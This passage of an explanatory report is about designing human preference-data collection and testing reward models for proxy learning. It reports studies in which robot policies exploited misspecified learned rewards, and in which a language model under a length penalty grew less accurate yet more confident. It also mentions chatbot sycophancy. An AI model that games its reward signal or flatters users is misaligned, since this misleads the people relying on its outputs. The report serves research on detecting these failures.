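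There seems to be little controlled evidence on written demonstrations. The Scale Labs tests mentioned earlier included supervised fine-tuning, but on synthetic tasks. Yang and colleagues found that small models were already sycophantic before preference training, but this doesn't show whether demonstrations were responsible, or which ones. Neither study varied writer, subject and length independently.

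The robot experiments still suggest a plan. Suppose the team wants 960 demonstrations from clinicians, programmers and teachers. If each group writes only about its own subject, the shared information between group and subject is 1. If half of each group's demonstrations answer everyday questions from a common pool, the shared information falls to 0.47. The everyday questions serve the same purpose as the third object, and nobody has to write outside their expertise.

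Within each group and type of question, the team randomly assigns half of the prompts a short target length and half a long one, which gives 80 demonstrations for each of the 12 combinations of group, question type and length. The team states the target length in the prompt so that the model can learn to base the length of its answer on the request instead of the subject. An expert then checks the answers for errors and missing facts, as with response pairs.

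A link between subject and style in a few hundred demonstrations may do less harm to a language model than to a robot, because language models are first trained on far more varied text than any robot dataset contains, and earlier data helped Gao and colleagues' robot combine features. But fine-tuning may mainly teach the model which of its existing styles to use, in which case even a small dataset could tie a style to a subject. To find out, the team could train one model on demonstrations in which each group writes only about its own subject at its usual length, and another on the same number of demonstrations from the planned collection, then compare the models' short answers to medical questions.

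## Testing whether the design worked

Teams usually test a reward model by holding back some of the labelled pairs from training and counting how many the model predicts correctly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that a reward model can pass this test and still train a policy that fails at its task.

### Accurate reward models and failing robots

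The researchers used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. The researchers recorded a skilled policy while replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones, which gave attempts of widely varying quality. A program labelled each pair of attempts by the true reward, so the labels contained no annotator errors. The largest training set contained 52,326 pairs, and the test set contained 1,770 pairs from separate recordings.

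| Task | Reward model's test accuracy (%) | Policy's success with the learned reward (%) | Policy's success with the true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

On all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one (45.0 against 3.4 on Reacher). Training had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, so poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain the failures.

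In the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. A sensible reward for closeness is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. But −|d| equals d for positions in front of the face, so a reward that rises with d fits the recordings just as well. The reward model learned something close to d, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head.

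The arm in the Reacher task folded up and spun. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received the joints' angles and speeds, and high speed was slightly correlated with reward in the recordings. Removing these distractor features improved the policy greatly, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number that remained. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the reward model misused the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward did depend on. A reward model can misuse other intended features in the same way. For example, if none of the answers in a team's data are too detailed, the reward model can't learn from that data where extra detail stops being useful.

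Increasing the training data from 780 to 52,326 preference pairs raised success from 6% to 60% on the feeding task, but only from 4% to 10% on Reacher. In a running task where the true reward depended mainly on speed, the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward. Collecting new preferences on the policy's own behaviour over 50 rounds did not solve the problem, although Tien and colleagues describe that test as preliminary. All these reward models were small networks with hand-chosen inputs, so the success rates are weak evidence of how often language models fail this way.

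### Pairs that break the correlation

A correlation-breaking test uses pairs in which the proxy and the intended feature favour different answers. Suppose the team trains one reward model on its first sample, in which the longer answer is accurate in 900 pairs and the shorter one in 100, and another on a balanced sample. As before, annotators ignore length and are right nine times in ten, and each model can identify the accurate answer in 75% of pairs. The first model then always picks the longer answer, while the second ignores length.

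| Test pairs | Correct labels come from | Model trained on the first sample (%) | Model trained on the balanced sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the original source | annotators | 82 | 70 |
| Accurate answer is longer | expert | 100 | 75 |
| Answers are equally long | expert | 75 | 75 |
| Accurate answer is shorter | expert | 0 | 75 |

The worse model scores 12 points higher on the ordinary test. Real reward models rarely rely on length so completely, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar saw the same pattern in their UltraFeedback experiment, where a test on familiar pairs showed little of the damage.

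The team should set aside the test prompts before it writes any versions of the answers, so that no version of a test answer enters the training data. With about 400 pairs per row, the team would be able to estimate each accuracy to within five points. It also needs all three lower rows, because a model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100% on the last row. For robots, the equivalent is to swap the cameras, as Xing and colleagues did.

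### What current benchmarks measure

RM-Bench is a public test built on this principle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that it has 1,327 samples, each with one prompt, three versions of a better answer and three of a worse one. According to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), the original answers are detailed and use Markdown formatting, and a language model rewrites each of them as detailed plain text and as a short answer. Matching each better version with each worse one gives nine pairs. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the three Easy pairs, the styles match in the three Normal pairs, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in the three Hard pairs.

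Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on public preference data. It scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where style and substance conflict and the model did worse than guessing. They then estimated how each training pair affected the three scores, gave more weight to pairs that should improve Hard at the expense of Easy, and retrained the model. Its score rose to 56.6% on Hard but fell to 73.6% on Easy and 69.1% on Normal.

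The overall score hardly changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%, so it did not show the effect. The Normal score did not rise either, which suggests that the new model relied less on style but was no better at recognising substance. RM-Bench's pairs guided the reweighting, so the benchmark's scores are not an independent test of the result.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 samples and mostly requires the reward model to find the best of four answers, so guessing would score about 25%. It is much harder than the original RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that one judge with 8 billion parameters scored 54.4% on the new version and 76.9% on the old one. But RewardBench 2 doesn't pair every style with every level of quality, so surface cues like those UNMASK found can help predict its labels.

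Recent results show that the two benchmarks measure different abilities. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of reward models on 26 million selected pairs. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to list the differences between two answers and separate material differences from stylistic ones before choosing an answer.

| Reward model | RM-Bench (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
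|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 9 billion parameters, original data | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| The same model after reweighting | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 74.4 | 61.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 82.6 | 78.2 |
| RightDiff, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 | no figure |

Chen and colleagues' smallest model beats the original model of Wang and colleagues by 7.5 points on RM-Bench but trails it by 16 on RewardBench 2. Chen and colleagues call their results state of the art, but they left out the Skywork model of the same size, which had scored 6.5 points higher on RM-Bench a year earlier. RM-Bench also covers only length and formatting, so the team still needs its own test pairs for confidence, flattery and the other proxies on its list.

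### Rewritten pairs and fresh annotators

An expert can establish which answer is accurate, but not whether people want the longer one. To find out, the team can show rewritten pairs to people who did not label the training data. The original annotators could share the habits the reward model learned from them, especially if a few people supplied most of the labels. The team should also use a different rewriter from the one that produced its training pairs, because the reward model may have learned to recognise signs of that rewriter's work.

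If the fresh annotators choose the longer version half the time and the reward model scores it higher 70% of the time, the model has learned a preference for length that the annotators don't share. If both rates are 65%, the team has to decide whether to accept the preference. With 300 pairs per proxy, each rate has a margin of error of five or six percentage points.

Fresh annotators need checking too. Besides the repeated items described earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing whether answers stay the same when the wording or order changes. These checks can't detect annotators who understand the question differently, because each may apply their own reading consistently. For example, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. The team could ask about the two qualities separately for some pairs and see which one each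 person's overall choices follow.

### Behaviour after optimization

A reward model that passes both tests may still fail on answers outside the test sets, because training changes which answers the policy writes. Best-of-N selection takes little compute and can be used to look for such failures. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks one. Suppose half of the policy's answers are accurate and half are long, and length is unrelated to accuracy. When choosing between two answers, the reward model trained on the balanced sample picks an accurate one 62.5% of the time and a long one 50% of the time. The reward model trained on the first sample picks an accurate answer 56% of the time and a long one 75% of the time. With eight answers to choose from, it would pick a long one more than 99% of the time.

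Full reinforcement learning, which the IMPEC study used in its grid worlds, is a stronger test. For language models, *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so the correction appeared to work. But the share of open factual questions the model answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty changed neither figure, so the penalty caused both changes.

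The paper also proves that scores on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such a failure, even if the tester knows the true reward. The proof varies only the policy that reinforcement learning starts from and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, so the test scores are identical in every case. After training, however, the policy may have improved without drifting towards another proxy, improved while drifting, drifted without improving, or become worse without drifting.

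The remedy is to compare policies trained with and without the correction, measuring both the true goal and the other proxies. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two starting models from different families. They also recommend reporting the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model, even though it leaves all rankings unchanged. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to certify success. Even the full procedure can only rule out shifts towards features that the team measures.

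### A trial of the collection method

These tests can find a fault in one reward model, but to judge whether the planned collection was worth its cost, the team also needs to know what its usual protocol would have produced with the same money. If an ordinary label costs $2, and rewriting and expert checks raise the cost to $3, a budget of $6,000 buys 3,000 ordinary pairs or 2,000 designed ones. A trial with equal numbers of pairs would not account for this disadvantage.

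Within each occupational group, the team would randomly assign each annotator to one of the two protocols for the whole study. Annotators on both protocols would receive prompts from the same pool during the same weeks. The reward models would start from the same language model and use the same training settings, and so would the policies.

Evaluators should not know which arm an answer comes from. Similarly, annotators in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared "Response A" with "Response B", and the researchers used a hidden key to work out which choices favoured the trained policy. In this trial, the length of an answer might reveal its arm, so the team could ask evaluators at the end to guess the arms, and treat the results with more caution if they guess well.

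The team also has to choose its main measure in advance. If evaluators chose directly between the two policies' answers, their own preference for longer answers would again influence the result. A better measure is the share of each policy's answers that are accurate and complete, on prompts where a short answer is enough.

### How many judgements the trial needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise in that share from 60% to 65%. For each arm, the number of independent judgements is

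n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a true difference. With p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.60, n is about 1,470. Detecting a rise from 60% to only 62% would require an n of about 9,300.

Judgements from one person are not independent, because some evaluators are stricter than others. If each evaluator makes m judgements, and any two judgements from the same evaluator have a correlation of r, the team has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. For 20 judgements and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each arm then needs about 2,870 judgements from 144 evaluators, or 288 evaluators in all.

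Blocking reduces the number of judgements needed. If every evaluator judges ten answers from each arm, a strict evaluator lowers the scores of both, and the strictness cancels out as long as it affects both arms equally. The factor then becomes 1 − r, or 0.95. The trial needs about 1,400 judgements per arm, and 140 evaluators can supply them for both arms.

However, this calculation covers only the comparison of these two policies, and another group of annotators or another training run might have given a different result. Wang and colleagues trained their reweighted model five times with different random seeds, and its Hard score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the trial's main measure varies as much between repeated collections, a five-point gap between two single policies could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, the trial would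 need about ten separate collections and training runs per arm, with 2,800 judgements per arm spread across them. Even ten may be too few, because new annotators would probably add more variation than new seeds do.

No published trial appears to compare a designed protocol with a usual one at equal cost and then test the resulting policies for proxy learning. The experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest because it compared the rewards learned from randomly assigned groups. In the training experiment, every group labelled the same pairs, and anyone who failed the comprehension or attention checks was replaced by someone who judged the same pairs. This allocation is a good model for future trials. But the experiment was not about proxies, and its repeated training runs divided up the labels of the same ten people per group, so they can't show how much the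 results would vary with different people.

For language models, Liu and colleagues compared reward models trained on labels from three annotation protocols. Under the full protocol, annotators followed guidelines written for each pair, looked up facts with a search engine and checked code by having it run. This protocol brought a gain of 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for raw human annotation. The difference suggests that careful procedures matter, but the same annotators worked under all three protocols, so practice under one could have affected their work under the next.

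### What developers disclose

Developers may have run such trials privately. In a chapter on preference data, Lambert calls its collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models is also unknown. Contracts with data suppliers often forbid buyers from releasing the data.

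In his account of a typical purchase, the supplier delivers pairs in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones because of quality problems. If the early batches contain a different mix of prompts or features, discarding them upsets the balance the team had planned. He puts the cost of a smaller contract at about $500,000. A buyer could run a trial within such a purchase by assigning half of the annotators to another protocol, although one contract might not support ten separate collections.

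This secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude about a deployed system. If a chatbot flatters its users, outsiders can measure the flattery, but they can't tell whether it came from confounded pairs, biased annotators, demonstrations or a later stage of training. They also can't confirm a developer's statement that it controlled for length during collection, since a good score on RM-Bench could also come from a correction applied afterward. Developers could make such statements checkable without releasing any conversations by publishing their instructions, the rule for assigning prompts to annotators, and a count of the pairs with each combination of features.
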